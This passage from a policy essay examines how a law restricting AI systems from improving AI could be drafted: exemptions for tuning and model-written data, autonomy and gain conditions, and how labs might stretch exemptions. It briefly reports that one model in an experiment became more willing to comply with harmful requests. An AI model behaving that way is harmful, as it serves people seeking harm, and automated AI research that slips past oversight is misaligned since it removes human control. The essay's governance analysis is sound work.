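Meanwhile, the permitted names came to cover more kinds of work. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that carried out "neural architecture research" in a closed loop of research, experiments and analysis. The system ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs that set new records for linear attention, a cheaper version of the mechanism that language models use to relate words to one another. A laboratory could plausibly call this architecture search, although the paper presents it as AI doing AI research.

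The meaning of "tuning" expanded even more clearly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) explains that the agent can change the architecture and the optimization, but not the data loading, the scoring or the five-minute training limit. This is almost exactly (E). Yet *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) included the agent among nine methods of hyperparameter optimization.

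That choice was honest, because all nine methods tried to improve the same model with the same 24 hours of computing. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent did slightly worse than the best classical method, with an average score of 0.9770 compared with 0.9768 (lower is better), so the closed list's mistake would have done no harm in this experiment. But a laboratory accused of breaking the law could cite the paper to show that experts treat code-writing agents as tuning methods, and could then run a much stronger agent under the same exemption.

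### What a list from 2026 already misses

The drafter wouldn't have found a timely warning in reference works. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2025) organizes the subject by established families, such as random, model-based and population-based search. It was a reasonable guide when it first appeared in 2024, but it was formally published in October 2025, only five months before Ferreira and colleagues' comparison.

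A careful drafter in mid-2026 would know about these problems and exempt tuning only within options that people had set in advance. But if the law also required people to choose which settings to tune, it would forbid a harmless shortcut. Ferreira and colleagues had a script extract 14 settings from the training code, and people then chose the permitted ranges.

The drafter would also have to exempt AI feedback and model-written data, since so much current training depends on them. Within months, agents were using these techniques as part of much broader work. *Athanor* (2026) describes an agent that examines a model's weaknesses, writes its own data and training programs, and decides which experiments to run. The data exemption would cover only part of this work, but a laboratory could use it as a starting point for arguing that the work is permitted.

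In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten leading models each trained an assistant from the same base model, which could only continue text. All ten succeeded within a week. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and its official assistant version on 12 capability benchmarks. If an agent did this mainly by writing examples and grading answers, most of its work would fit the entries for model-written data and AI feedback, even though nobody had directed the project step by step.

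Chen and colleagues suggest a distinction that a drafter could use instead, between "bounded" improvement, which works toward a fixed standard set outside the system, and open-ended improvement, which can also change the standard. Exempting bounded improvement would allow (A) and (B), but also (E), because a person chose the agent's score. The distinction would therefore be a poor exemption by itself, but a useful extra condition, since a system that rewrites its own goals is especially worrying.

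### The same functional words in different years

The joint test doesn't need a new entry for every technique. Zoph and Le's 2017 search meets only the autonomy condition, because its controller chose thousands of designs, but only from a menu. Constitutional AI (2022) also meets that condition, but its model wrote answers and judgments, not algorithms. AlphaEvolve (2025) could write algorithms without step-by-step review, but it cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. The test would allow all three, which seems right for 2017 and 2022, and defensible for 2025.

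By 2026 the same words cover far more. Agents now help engineer training software, speed up chips and discover algorithms, and they can run complete research projects, according to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). Claude led almost none of Anthropic's measured work in February and about a quarter in August. Leading work doesn't mean working without review, but a condition that once covered unusual experiments is starting to cover routine work.

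The gain condition can also begin to apply quickly and without warning. In its draft agreement, MIRI estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability drops by about 42% in six months. Because the savings compound, AI systems would exceed the 10% limit once they were responsible for roughly a fifth of that progress. If progress were proportional to work, Anthropic would have been far below the limit in February and over it in August. This is a crude estimate, since some work matters much more than other work.

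Whether this growth is a defect depends on what the law is for. Someone who wants to stop AI from improving AI would say that the clause was finally working as intended. A laboratory would say that Parliament or Congress had banned a rare practice and that the ban now covered a quarter of the industry's research. Both descriptions could be accurate. The laboratory would also have more reason each month to argue for a weaker meaning of "examining", so the clause might come to prohibit less without any change to its wording.

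Replacing "and" with "or" would make the growth much worse. Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the papers they surveyed, software judges the improvements and people check only the outcomes, so most of that research would meet the autonomy condition and be illegal. In the part of the survey suitable for measuring growth, the number of papers rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Paper counts measure researchers' interest better than laboratories' daily work, but a ban on nearly everything in such an active field wouldn't last long.

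The joint test has gaps as well. In *RSI Arena*, agents built assistants largely on their own and presumably wrote the training code, but none of the assistants had to approach the best general-purpose models, so the gain condition would probably leave the project legal. In a second stage, the agents received human votes on their assistants and had three more days to improve them. Benchmark gains were modest, but one model became more willing to comply with harmful requests, a change that a test based only on capability gains would miss.

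### Which errors a regulator could correct in time

Under the renewable clause, accidental bans on harmless methods are the easiest errors to correct. If Anthropic had applied in mid-December 2022 to use AI feedback, the regulator could have added an exemption by mid-March 2023. But Anthropic knew that the method worked because it had run the experiment, which the ban would have prevented. The regulator would need to allow small trials before anyone could show that a technique deserved a permanent exemption.

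A badly chosen numerical limit is also fairly easy to fix. Zoph and Le's search took more than 400,000 chip-hours, far above the limit of 5,000, but the chips were much slower than today's and the search was closed. A regulator could have set a higher limit in 2017 and lowered it as chips improved. It could similarly allow automatic repairs like those in Li's project if they only got a crashed experiment running again.

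A permitted name that has become too broad is harder to deal with. Suppose that in January 2025 the regulator had exempted "hyperparameter tuning" for two years. Ferreira and colleagues' paper appeared in March 2026, so an official who waited for the renewal date would have acted ten months after it was published. The growth in Claude's role at Anthropic took only six months. Letting the regulator suspend an exemption immediately would help, but only if someone there read the paper and understood what it meant for the law.

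Some errors can't be corrected. The agent in (E) can find a better learning algorithm in an afternoon, and people will still know the algorithm after the exemption is withdrawn. A rule like MIRI's whitelist could still keep the algorithm out of large training runs, but only where inspectors can see the chips.

The functional clause raises a different problem because it covers more ordinary work as agents take over that work. A regulator could keep exempting such work, and each exemption might look reasonable, but enough exemptions would permit automated AI research without a vote by the legislature.
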